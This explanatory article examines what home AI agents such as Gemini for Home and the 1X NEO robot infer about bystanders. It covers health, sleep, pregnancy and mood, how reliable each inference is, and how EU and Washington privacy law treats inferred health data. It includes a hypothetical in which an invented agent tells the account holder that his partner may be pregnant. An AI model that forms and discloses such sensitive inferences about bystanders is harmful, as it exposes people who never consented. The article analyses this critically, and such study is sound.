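# What home AI agents infer about the people they observe, and whom they should tell

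## Home agents, their sensors and the people they observe

A home agent is an AI system that senses a home continuously, interprets what it senses, and can answer questions or act. It may be a smart speaker, a subscription service attached to security cameras, or a robot that walks from room to room. In most homes one person, called the account holder, installs the system, controls its settings and receives its reports. Anyone else the system senses is a bystander, including people who live there. If a man sets up the cameras in his home, his wife is a bystander, and so is a visiting plumber.

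Cameras and voice assistants have been common in homes for years. In the mid-2020s, companies began connecting them to general-purpose AI models, which can describe a scene in a sentence, store the description, and retrieve it when someone asks. Like an ordinary camera, a home agent records the people who walk past it, but it also draws conclusions about them and usually reports those conclusions to someone else.

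### From sensor to report

Older smart cameras saved a clip and sent "motion detected" to a phone when enough of the picture changed from one frame to the next. Later models added a few fixed labels, such as "person" or "package", but someone still had to watch the clip to find out what had happened. Google's *Gemini for Home* replaced those alerts with descriptions of events. In Google's launch post, the example is a delivery that the old software could report only as a person and a package, while the new system reports that a postal driver is putting a package on the porch and walking away.

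A home agent processes what it observes in several steps. A sensor detects a change and captures a short stretch of data, such as a clip of the front door. A multimodal model, meaning an AI model that handles images and sound as well as text, turns the clip into a written description. The system saves the description with the time and the camera's name, usually next to the clip. A language model can then use the saved material to summarize the day or answer a question. Some systems also act, for instance by locking a door or switching on a light.

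Products differ in the details, and their makers publish little about how they work internally. Google does tell customers that they can search for events by their descriptions, so its system relies at least partly on the written record.

That written record may matter more to bystanders than the camera does. Suppose a man wants to know when his partner came home each night of the past week. He can find out from a home agent by typing one question, whereas with an ordinary security camera he would have to search seven evenings of video, which most people would not bother to do. He can ask even if he had no suspicions at the time, because the system described every arrival.

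### What the sensors record

Home agents can draw on quite different kinds of hardware:

- A camera records images, and with infrared light it can do so in the dark.
- A microphone records speech, along with footsteps, crying, running water and the television.
- A radar sensor sends out radio waves and records the reflections, which give the distance and movement of a body, down to the rise and fall of a chest.
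- Wi-Fi sensing records how a moving person disturbs the radio signals that already pass between a router and other devices.
- A motion sensor records that something warm crossed its field of view, and when.
- A door sensor records the times at which a door opens and closes.
- A power meter records how much electricity the home draws over time.
- A robot's cameras record whatever is in front of the robot, in whichever room it happens to be.

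A door sensor produces far less data than a camera, but less data can reveal just as much about a person. If the front door opens at 7:50 and the power draw then drops to almost nothing until four, an agent can infer that nobody was home. Radar and Wi-Fi sensors have no lens, and Wi-Fi signals pass through interior walls, so a guest has nothing to notice and no obvious way to step out of range.

Robots have additional senses. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a humanoid whose hands register touch and control their force, so it can pick up a glass without breaking it.

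### Three systems in December 2026

Gemini for Home is the only one of the three that ordinary households can readily use today. It replaces Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays, and adds three main functions to its Nest cameras and doorbells. It writes a description of each recorded event, such as a dog barking and digging in the garden, and puts a short version in the phone alert. Every evening it produces a summary of the day's events at home, called a Home Brief. Users can also ask questions about past footage, by voice or through a search box named Ask Home. Google's sample questions include when the dog walker came by and what time the kids got home, both of which are about bystanders.

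Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists nine sounds that the system's descriptions can mention, including footsteps, breaking glass, a gunshot, and screaming or crying. Speech is not on the list. The camera captures audio only after something visible, such as a person or a vehicle, triggers a recording, but the clip may still contain conversation that the account holder can play back.

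A user can keep a library of familiar faces and search for events by person. The results include every event in which that person's face appeared, even if other people were there too, so a parent who searches for their son will also see the friends who were with him.

Google offers the camera functions in 20 countries, on the Advanced tier of its paid Home Premium plan, and only to adults who are Admins in the app. An Admin must accept a set of disclosures before choosing which cameras to include. The setup steps don't include a disclosure screen for anyone else in the home.

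Google kept adding features to the product in 2026. In June it improved the recognition of familiar faces and sounds (McNeal, 2026, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*) and gave its cameras a "Pet Memory" (Diaz, 2026, *Pets are family, too*). On November 4 Google said that the descriptions, the Home Brief and video search were coming to AT&T Connected Life, a professionally monitored home security service, which Google calls the first security service on its platform to get them (Chen, 2026, *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform*). But a week later Google was repairing failed live streams and missing event thumbnails on older Nest cameras (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*). Gemini's written summaries also contain errors.

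NEO is a humanoid robot from 1X, a robotics company founded in Norway and backed by OpenAI. It stands about 168 cm tall, runs for four hours on a charge, and answers questions using a built-in language model. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). When NEO cannot manage a chore, a remote operator employed by the company can see through its cameras and steer it.

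It is hard for outsiders to tell how much NEO can do alone. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. That test is old for this field. 1X (2026) announced a new model in January 2026, trained on internet video and data from its robots. The model is meant to let NEO attempt requests involving objects and rooms it has never encountered. As of July, Vargas still thought NEO needed to work more reliably on its own before it could handle everyday chores.

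NEO's availability is also less certain than the publicity suggests. According to 1X's *NEO Factory*, the company took orders for 10,000 robots, its entire production capacity for the next year, within five days of the launch in October 2025. It has since opened a plant in Hayward, California, that can build that many in its first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reports a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, production is under way and 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026. As of early December, it is unclear whether any paying household has one.

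1X has promised some protection for the people around its NEO robot. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, NEO will not enter certain zones of the home and will have an option to blur the faces of people it meets. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes another device, also from 1X, a NEO head without the body that would sit on a mantelpiece and control the home.

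The third system is a speaker with a camera that OpenAI is reportedly building with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer whose hardware startup it bought for $6.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on hardware and told a court that its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. Almost all other details about the speaker come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

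The Information reported in February that OpenAI's first device, a smart speaker, would have a camera and would learn about its users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Bloomberg published a fuller account in July, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. The speaker would have no screen, but it would have a camera, other sensors and parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. It would also have access to personal information such as emails and use it to learn about its owner. In August, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would cost $300 to $400, launch in 2027 and have lights to show when it is listening, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

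In January, an OpenAI executive said the company would unveil its device in the second half of 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*). As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The design may change before the device goes on sale, and Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets that Apple says went into the hardware.

The speaker reportedly runs on a battery, so its owner can carry it from the laundry room to the kitchen and later leave it in a bedroom. This matters a good deal for bystanders. People who live with a fixed camera learn where it points and can avoid it, but they lose that knowledge when a camera moves around the house, whether a person or a walking robot carries it.

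### The example household

An invented family helps show who gains from a home agent and who is exposed. Dan lives with his partner Maya, their 15-year-old son Leo, and Dan's 78-year-old mother Ruth. Ana, a part-time nanny, comes on weekday afternoons. Their home agent, also invented, can describe events, recognise the people in them, remember what it has described, and answer questions about any of it. It combines abilities that companies now sell separately or have only promised.

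Dan is the account holder, and the other four are bystanders. He bought the equipment, chose where to put the cameras and pays the subscription. He gets the daily summary on his phone and can search the footage, change the settings or delete a recording.

Dan could make Maya a second administrator but has not, so for now she depends on him to learn what the system has recorded about her. Leo cannot have that role under Google's current rules because he is not an adult. Ruth talks to the speaker every day and likes it, but using the agent gives her no control over it. She may not realise that the speaker that plays her music belongs to the same system as the camera in the hall. Ana works in the home, and her employer can review what the system records of her afternoons there.

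Dan is also out at work for most of the day, so the system records him least, even though he controls it. It records Ruth most because she is nearly always at home.

### Observation, inference, storage and disclosure

Objections to a home agent often fail to distinguish between four things it does at different times. An observation is what a sensor records directly, such as an image, a sound or a movement. An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what the sensor recorded. Storage means keeping either for later. Disclosure means passing either to any person or organisation, including the account holder.

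Ana is due at 3:00 one afternoon, and at 3:20 the doorbell camera films a woman walking up to the door. The film is the observation. The system matches her face to Ana's, compares the time with the family calendar, and concludes that Ana is late. Both her identity and her lateness are inferences, because the camera recorded only an image and the match could be wrong. The system saves "Ana arrived 20 minutes late," and that evening the line appears in Dan's summary. This is a disclosure about Ana, although Dan would probably call it a notification. If the model runs on a company's servers, the system made an earlier disclosure when it uploaded the clip.

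The order can vary. The system can infer that "Ana is often late" only after it has stored clips from several afternoons, and this inference reveals more about her than any single clip does.

A designer could stop the process at any of these points. The camera could stay off during Ana's hours. The system could film the door without checking her arrival against the calendar, or make the comparison and then discard it. It could also keep the record and show it to Ana first, so that she could explain that Maya had asked her to come at 3:20 that week. Maya asked her in person on the street, where the house has no sensors.

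## Inference about health and habits

The home agent needed a face and a calendar to conclude that Ana was late. Inferring something about a person's health usually takes more steps, and can start from non-medical signals such as a radio echo or the time a kettle was switched on. Some of the steps rest on physics and are hard to dispute. Others are statistical, and researchers have mostly tested them on people who slept in a laboratory or lived alone, so they may be less reliable in Dan's home, which has four residents, a shared bed and a nanny.

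### From a moving chest to a breathing rate

A bedside radar can track a sleeper's chest movements from the phase of the wave that bounces off the chest, meaning how far along its cycle the wave is when it returns. If the chest rises by a distance d towards the sensor, the wave's round trip gets shorter by 2d. Each wavelength λ of distance changes the phase by one full cycle, or 2π radians, so the phase changes by 2π × 2d/λ = 4πd/λ. *PrivyWave* (2025), a paper on sensing heartbeats wirelessly, uses the same formula.

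A breath that moves the chest by 5 mm changes the phase of a reflected 5 GHz Wi-Fi signal, which has a wavelength of about 6 cm, by 4π × 5/60, or about 1 radian, a sixth of a cycle. A 60 GHz radar signal has a wavelength of 5 mm, so the same breath changes its phase by 4π, or about 12.6 radians. That is exactly two cycles, so the wave is back at its starting phase at the top of the breath. A sensor that took one reading before the breath and one at the top would register no movement.

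*Scalable Multisubject Vital Sign Monitoring With mmWave FMCW Radar and FPGA Prototyping* (2025) explains that the phase becomes ambiguous once a movement exceeds a quarter of a wavelength, here 1.25 mm. Radars avoid this problem by taking many readings a second. A chest that rises 5 mm in two seconds moves less than 0.1 mm between readings taken 30 times a second, so software can add up the small changes and recover the whole breath.

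The short wavelength also makes it possible to detect heartbeats. A heartbeat moves the chest by only 0.2 to 0.5 mm, according to *Improved VMD Based Remote Heartbeat Estimation Utilizing 60GHz mmWave Radar* (2025). A movement of 0.25 mm changes the phase of the reflected signal by about 0.6 radians at 60 GHz, but by only 0.05 radians at a Wi-Fi wavelength of 6 cm.

With Wi-Fi, the sender and receiver are also in different places, so the path changes by less than 2d and the formula gives only an upper limit (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *High-Fidelity and Location-Robust Respiratory Waveform Monitoring with Single-Antenna WiFi*). Cheap single-antenna receivers also measure phase too noisily for it to be much use, but they can measure signal strength, which depends on how the wave reflected from the chest combines with the wave that arrives directly. The two waves reinforce or cancel each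 other according to the cosine of the phase difference between them.

This makes the result depend on where the sleeper lies. Suppose each breath swings the phase difference by 1 radian. On the steep part of the cosine curve, the cosine changes by 0.96. At the bottom of the curve, it changes by only 0.12, and it falls and rises again within a single inhalation, so one breath can look like two. A sleeper who shifts by a few centimeters may move from the steep part to the bottom. A Wi-Fi signal contains many slightly different frequencies, and Wang and colleagues deal with this problem by selecting the ones that respond well at the person's current position. They tested the method on 30 people, and it worked at distances of up to seven meters.

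### From breathing to sleep and disease

Inferring sleep stage requires a trained model, whereas breathing rate can be found by counting peaks. Breathing tends to be slow and even in deep sleep and irregular in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Radio Waves Tell Us about Sleep*, trained a neural network to recognize such patterns. During training, a second network with access to brain waves guided it. Compared with standard sleep-lab recordings of 880 patients, the network was 80.5% accurate at assigning each 30 seconds of the night to one of four stages (awake, light, deep or REM). Sleep technicians who score the same night agree with one another about 83% of the time, so the network is nearly as reliable as they are. Sleep staging of this kind is now reaching products. *The Breakthrough of Sleep* (2026) describes a bedside lamp that stages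 sleep with a built-in radar, which its developers checked against 1,022 lab-scored nights.

Inferring a disease from breathing is a longer step, and the best-known attempt concerns Parkinson's. The idea has a plausible mechanism, because Parkinson's damages parts of the brainstem that control breathing, often years before a tremor appears. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals* (Nature Medicine, 2022), Yang, Yuan and colleagues gathered 11,964 nights of breathing data from 7,671 people, 757 of whom had Parkinson's. Their neural network scored each night of breathing between 0 and 1.

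For the hardest test, the researchers held back all the data from one hospital, the Mayo Clinic, until they had finished the model. On the 1,920 people in that data, 644 of whom had Parkinson's, the model reached an AUC of 0.85. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model correctly identified 80% of the people with Parkinson's and wrongly flagged about 27% of the others.

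All of those people wore breathing belts in a sleep lab. Yang and colleagues tested the radio version on only 53 people, 25 of them with Parkinson's. It did a little better than the belt version on single nights (an AUC of 0.91), and it classified all 53 people correctly when the researchers took each person's median score over many nights. The result is striking, but the sample was small and favorable. One of the groups in the radio data was limited to people who lived with at most one other person and one pet, and the researchers discarded nights on which a fan or a pet near the sleeper had distorted the signal. The model also flagged nine of 12 people from breathing recorded before their diagnosis, which hints at early detection, but 12 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

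### What the newest radio studies add

Measuring the heart rate of one person lying in bed is now nearly a solved problem. *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring* (Gruzewska, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, reports an average error of 0.85 beats per minute using the radar chip in Google's Nest Hub display. The data came from 119 of the 356 overnight sessions recorded, the ones in which every sensor had worked properly. The error rose to 4.1 beats per minute with a type of radar chip that many phones already contain, tested in two-minute recordings of people sitting still. Neither dataset included rooms with several people.

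Far cheaper hardware seems to work as well, although the evidence is weaker. In *PulseFi*, Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka (2025) used small hobbyist devices to estimate heart rate from Wi-Fi signal strength, with an error of about half a beat per minute. Seven volunteers sat in a chair between two of the devices in a library room. The error was even smaller on a second dataset, which covered 118 people, mostly young, in a small controlled room. But the researchers cut the recordings into windows that overlapped almost completely, then shuffled the data for training. The training and test data may therefore have contained near-copies of the same few heartbeats, which would make the reported error too low.

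Many antidepressants delay and shorten REM sleep, and this shows in a sleeper's breathing. Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use From a Single Night of Sleep*, trained a model on more than 62,000 nights from about 20,000 people, some 1,800 of whom took antidepressants. Its AUC was 0.84 overall. It did best on the most widely prescribed kinds, with an AUC above 0.9 for each of the common SSRIs, such as sertraline. It was barely better than guessing on bupropion, which affects sleep differently.

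Part of the data came from radio sensors in the homes of 145 people, 42 of whom were on antidepressants. The AUC for this group was 0.88. Although the paper's title refers to a "single night", Mirzazadeh and colleagues averaged each person's nightly scores before calculating the AUC, and people in the home group contributed about 260 nights each. In the largest group with one night per person, participants wore a sensor under the nose, and the AUC was 0.81. A home agent can observe a resident over many nights, so the averaged figure may be more relevant.

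Mirzazadeh and colleagues want doctors to use the method to check whether patients are taking their pills. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness it treats. Someone who learned the result would probably conclude that the person is depressed, but the data don't establish this, since doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and chronic pain.

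In *Physiology as Language*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), from the same MIT laboratory, trained a model on 28,394 people to reconstruct a sleeper's brain waves from breathing. They could estimate a person's age from the reconstruction with an average error of about five years. In sleep labs, reconstruction from radio reflections was almost as accurate as reconstruction from a breathing belt (an error of 8% rather than 7%). *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, published in January 2026, reports useful predictions of 130 conditions, including dementia and heart failure, from one night of full laboratory recording. Neither study tested whether brain waves reconstructed from a bedside radar could be used to forecast dementia, and errors in the reconstruction would carry over into the forecast.

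Radar and Wi-Fi can both track a sleeper's breathing in a shared bedroom. Radar can separate people by their distance from the sensor, and the breathing signal that Yang and colleagues extracted had a correlation of 0.91 with a chest belt's even when the sleeper had a bed partner. *WiRainbow* (2025) tracked breathing over Wi-Fi with a second person in the room or a fan running by the bed, though it needed a special antenna that sends different frequencies in different directions.

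An agent can detect two sleepers more easily than it can tell them apart. If Maya and Dan swap sides for a week because of his bad shoulder, the agent may record a change in Maya's heart rate when it is actually measuring Dan's. A disease model would then use Dan's readings to produce Maya's score.

### Motion sensors, kettles and dementia

People with dementia often cannot describe their symptoms, so researchers have looked for signs of illness in how these people move around the home. They use motion sensors, which are much simpler than radar. A sensor in the bathroom records the time of each visit, and several in a row along a hallway measure walking speed by timing a person from one sensor to the next.

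In 2012 Hiroko Dodge and colleagues published a study in Neurology that used hallway sensors in this way with 93 older people. Those with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes dementia, were more likely to walk slowly, and their speed varied in different ways over time. All 93 lived alone, so the researchers could assume that nearly every movement in the hall belonged to the participant.

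In a 2024 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Alexander Capstick and colleagues used a model to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia. These infections send many people with dementia to hospital, and they tend to cause restless nights and extra trips to the bathroom. The researchers used 27,828 days of activity and sleep data from the homes of 117 people with dementia. On people who were not in the training data, the model detected 65% of infections and correctly cleared 71% of the days without one. Sorting the scores into bands of risk raised those figures to 75% and 88%. This is accurate enough to suggest a urine test, as the researchers intended, but not nearly accurate enough for a diagnosis.

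Researchers are also starting to use radar to measure sleep. *Using Legacy Polysomnography Data to Train a Radar System to Quantify Sleep* (2026) describes a system for older adults and people with dementia, trained on existing sleep-lab recordings.

An agent can tell which appliances are in use without a sensor on each one. George Hart developed a method at MIT in the 1980s for picking out individual appliances from a home's total power draw, and described it in a 1992 paper. Each appliance raises the total by a characteristic amount when it switches on and lowers it by the same amount when it switches off. An electric kettle might add two or three kilowatts for a few minutes. An agent with months of this data can work out that someone makes tea at about 7:10 every morning, and notice when they stop.

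A cold kettle at noon is a fair reason to telephone a widow who lives alone, but it means very little in Dan's home, where Leo may have got up first or Ruth may have switched to juice. The power meter doesn't show who pressed the switch, and Ruth's night-time bathroom visits get mixed up with everyone else's unless a camera or bed sensor identifies her. The inference improves with more intrusive sensors, which is an uncomfortable property in a health service.

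### Coughs and voices

A smart speaker can detect coughs through its microphone and count them fairly reliably if it can distinguish a resident's coughs from those on television. In 2018, Amazon received a patent describing a voice assistant that detects a user's cough and sniffle and offers to sell them cough drops. The patent shows how directly a sound could lead to a sales offer based on someone's health, though it doesn't mean Amazon built the feature.

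Identifying the illness behind a cough has gone much worse. In 2020 Jordi Laguarta and colleagues at MIT reported that a model could detect 98.5% of COVID-19 cases from forced coughs recorded on phones and computers. A much larger British study, published by Harry Coppock and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2024, showed how such results can come about. The team collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results. Their classifiers initially reached an AUC of 0.85, but this fell to 0.62 when the researchers compared infected and uninfected people matched by age, sex, symptoms and other recorded characteristics. The classifiers had mostly been detecting that people felt ill, which those people already knew. A home agent that labels Leo's cough as COVID-19 is probably making the same mistake.

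Speech is a somewhat better indicator than coughing for some conditions. Depression can make a person talk more slowly and with less variation in pitch. In 2025 Alexa Mazur and colleagues reported in the Annals of Family Medicine on a commercial tool that analyzes at least 25 seconds of free speech. They compared its output with a standard depression questionnaire, using recordings from nearly 15,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The tool detected 71% of the people whose answers indicated moderate or severe depression and correctly did not flag 74% of the others.

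Those adults had agreed to speak into a device, one at a time. An agent in a kitchen would have to separate one voice from the others at a family dinner and identify the speaker. It would also need to distinguish a depressed person from one who has a cold or slept badly. Emotion recognition, which aims to detect passing moods, has its own problems.

### What language models add

Every inference described so far required someone to decide what to look for, collect recordings from patients and train a model. A language model needs none of that preparation because it already contains extensive general knowledge about illness and daily life, which it can apply to whatever the home agent has written down.

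Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured this ability on text in their 2023 paper *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details the users had not stated, such as where they lived, their income and their relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. For instance, it could place a writer in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver the city is known for. In 2024, Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues repeated the exercise with images posted on Reddit, many of which showed no people, and the best model was right 78% of the time. Today's models are considerably more capable than the ones tested in either study.

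A household log contains less self-description and more repetition. *SMH-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how well models handle such logs. It tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and the best model completed 85% of the tasks. Several scored above 90% on questions about the current state of the home, but they did less well at setting up automations. So models can now find and add up the readings without much difficulty. The benchmark does not measure how often they are right when they infer something about a resident to explain those readings.

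The risk is easiest to see when the agent has a camera. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term inferential privacy for the problem of an agent combining harmless observations into a sensitive conclusion. In their example, a robot finds a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers diabetes. They argue that the harm begins when the agent forms and keeps the conclusion, since it can later act on it or pass it on. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, but the example is realistic. The evidence that someone has diabetes is also very strong, because few people without it keep an insulin pen. The evidence about whose pen it is, however, is again weak. On a shared kitchen counter, it could belong to Ruth, Leo or a friend of Leo's who is staying the night.

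### How an agent could conclude that Maya is pregnant

Suppose that over six weeks the motion sensor in the hall detects more trips to the bathroom at night. The bedroom radar shows Maya going to bed an hour earlier and sleeping less soundly. The family's grocery orders no longer include her usual wine, but now include ginger tea and folic acid. Dan asks the agent why Maya seems so tired, and it replies that she may be pregnant.

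The first steps of the inference are sound. Somebody walked to the bathroom at 1:10, 3:05 and 5:20. If the radar showed Maya's side of the bed empty at those times, the agent can reasonably attribute the visits to her, though it can't be certain who sleeps where. Comparing them with her earlier weeks is simple arithmetic. An agent that stopped there could truthfully report that Maya is getting up more often at night than she did in October.

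The agent can only guess at the cause of the change. The model has correctly learned that early pregnancy often causes frequent urination and tiredness, but the agent has to infer the cause from the symptoms, and these symptoms have many other possible causes. Maya could have a bladder infection or be taking a new medicine, or she could be getting up because Ruth calls out at night.

The shopping seems to be better evidence. In 2012 Charles Duhigg reported in the New York Times Magazine that the retailer Target had found about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain supplements, that together let it estimate how likely a shopper was to be pregnant. But a wrong guess costs a retailer only a coupon, so it can tolerate many of them. Doctors advise women to take folic acid before they conceive as well as afterwards, so buying it would also fit a couple who are still trying. Doctors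 also prescribe it alongside methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, and since the whole family shares the grocery account, it may be for Ruth.

The agent makes its largest error when it combines the clues. Three signs of pregnancy are much stronger evidence than one only if they do not share another cause. Suppose Ruth has just started treatment for arthritis and needs help at night. That would explain Maya's broken sleep, her early bedtimes and the folic acid, and Maya may have given up wine because she is exhausted. Most of the evidence would then come from one fact about Ruth, which the agent has counted several times as a fact about Maya.

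If the kitchen camera's description also mentioned a positive pregnancy test, and the test was Maya's, the conclusion that she is pregnant would no longer be a guess. With or without that evidence, Dan has heard the conclusion from a speaker, perhaps before Maya has told anyone or even knows herself.

### Whether an inferred condition counts as health data

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. It may also need a justification to process a home agent's conclusion like "Maya may be pregnant," depending on whether these categories include information that the agent inferred and no doctor or patient supplied.

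In the leading judgment, case C-184/20 (August 2022), the EU Court of Justice held that data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction, get the same protection as data that contain it explicitly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an official ethics commission published much of this online. One director refused to file a declaration. A partner's name is not on the list of special categories, but the Court gave it the same protection because readers could deduce the director's sexual orientation from it.

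Two later judgments are closer to Maya's situation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. So a company could not defend a stored inference about pregnancy by showing that it was wrong. In the Lindenapotheke case of October 2024, the Court treated customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. An order of folic acid on a family account raises much the same question, since it may not be clear who the folic acid is for.

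In the EU, a written inference about a resident's pregnancy or Parkinson's disease is probably health data. It is less clear whether the data behind the inference is too. A log of bathroom visits could reveal an infection to anyone who analyzed it, and a broad interpretation of C-184/20 would make the log health data even before anyone did. But that interpretation would also cover almost everything a home agent records about a person, including when they use the kettle, and the Court has not ruled on a case like that. Dan may be exempt from these duties under the household exemption, which excludes purely personal or household activity from EU and UK data protection law, but a company that processes the data for its own purposes is not.

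Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers inferences. Its definition of consumer health data expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health information, including by algorithms or machine learning. The act also defines "collect" to include inferring, so a company that infers a pregnancy from bathroom visits and groceries has collected health data, just as if the woman had typed it into a form.

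The act's definition of a consumer leaves out anyone acting in an employment context, which probably excludes domestic workers such as Ana during their hours in the house. The act protects Maya more strongly than most privacy laws would. A company may collect health data only with the person's consent or as far as necessary to provide something that person has requested. Dan, not Maya, requested the home agent, so the company would need her consent before its system inferred that she was pregnant.

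## Inference about mood, intentions and relationships

A pregnancy test could show whether the agent's guess about Maya was right, but no test could show whether she is unhappy with Dan. Researchers can check a radar's reading of breathing rate against a belt around the chest, and a measurement of walking speed against a stopwatch. They have no instrument that measures sadness or resentment, so they have to compare a mood-sensing system's output with what people report about their own feelings, or with what onlookers think those people feel, and the two can disagree.

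Moods are also hard to infer from behaviour. A raised voice in the kitchen may mean that someone is angry, excited about a football match, or not wearing their hearing aid. Intentions and relationships are even harder to infer, because they depend on things the agent may not have observed, such as what a couple agreed last year or what someone's boss said that morning.

### Faces and voices

Much emotion-recognition software assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies to find out how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how often people who make that face feel the emotion. The link was stronger than chance but far too weak to rely on. Adults scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also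 scowl when they concentrate or hear a bad joke. Software may detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

Barrett and other colleagues later studied photographs of professional actors, who should be able to show emotions as clearly as anyone. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* explains that the actors posed the same emotion in many ways, and that similar poses did not reliably express the same emotion. Volunteers also judged the photographs with and without the scenario each actor was playing, and the scenario influenced their judgments more than the face did. A kitchen camera would therefore have trouble inferring Maya's emotions, because it records her face but usually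 misses what she is reacting to.

Inferring emotion from voices is not much easier. In a 2024 competition called the Odyssey challenge, teams tried to sort clips of podcast speech into eight emotions. The winners scored about 0.36, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. *MME-Emotion* (2025) tested 20 multimodal models on recognizing emotions and intentions, among other tasks, in more than 6,000 video clips. The best model scored 39.3%. Today's models are considerably more capable and would probably do better.

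Even a model with a higher score could be wrong about what people feel. In the podcast data, the correct answer for each clip was the emotion a group of listeners had chosen, and nobody asked the speakers what they had felt. A model with a perfect score would be as skilled as those listeners at naming emotions, but the listeners may have been wrong. If Maya smiles through dinner after a terrible day, a panel of strangers would call her happy, and so would the model. Doubts about the science are among the reasons the EU has banned most emotion recognition at work.

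### Heartbeats and feelings

*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016) describes EQ-Radio, the best-known attempt to detect emotions that may not show on the face. The system uses radio signals to measure breathing and tiny differences in the time between heartbeats, and infers emotion from both. Breathing masks the heartbeats in the radio signal, but it moves the chest slowly, so the researchers analyzed the signal's acceleration, in which the heart's quick contractions stand out. The system measured the length of each beat with an average error of 3.2 milliseconds, or 0.43%.

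For the emotion test, 12 people, half of them with acting experience, sat alone in a conference room and used memories, music or photos to evoke anger, sadness, joy or pleasure. Afterwards they reported when they had felt the emotion, and the researchers used those reports as labels, which is a better standard than a stranger's opinion. The team collected 100 two-minute recordings for each of the four emotions, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. A model trained on one person's recordings identified the emotion in that person's other recordings 87% of the time. When the researchers trained it on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, accuracy fell to 72.3%.

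They also ran the test with an ECG monitor, which measures the heartbeat through electrodes on the skin. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 88.2% and 73.2%. This suggests that almost all the errors came from inferring feelings from the heartbeat rather than from measuring it by radio, so a better radar would not remove them.

MIT CSAIL's project page, *EQ-Radio*, gives the accuracy as 87%. The lower figure is the relevant one for most bystanders. For the system to reach 87%, participants supplied an average of about 33 recordings each and named the emotion in every one. Maya would have to do something similar for Dan's agent to read her mood that accurately, and she has no reason to if she has never agreed to mood sensing.

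Zhao and colleagues also filmed the participants and ran the images through Microsoft's emotion software, this time with "neutral" as one of four options. The software was right 39.5% of the time. It recognized 98% of the neutral recordings but only 11% of the sad ones and 2% of the angry ones, because people remembering something painful often don't show it. The software is ten years old, but newer camera systems also can't detect a feeling that doesn't show on someone's face.

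Anger is harder to detect reliably in an ordinary week than in the experiment, because strong emotions are rare. EQ-Radio recognized a little over 70% of the angry recordings from people it had not trained on, and mislabeled about 9% of their other recordings as angry. Suppose an agent with the same error rates scores 500 two-minute stretches of Maya's week, and she is angry in ten of them. It would catch about seven and raise about 44 false alarms, so roughly six in seven reports of anger would be wrong. The real figure could well be worse, because the participants sat alone and the method can't cope with someone walking around.

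### Errors in camera summaries

Reviewers who tried Gemini for Home in late 2025 tested whether it could describe what was in front of the camera, which should be much easier than inferring mood. Whitwam (2025), in *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, used three cameras in a home with dogs. Gemini mistook one of the dogs for a deer, reported people in empty rooms, and sometimes reported one person as several.

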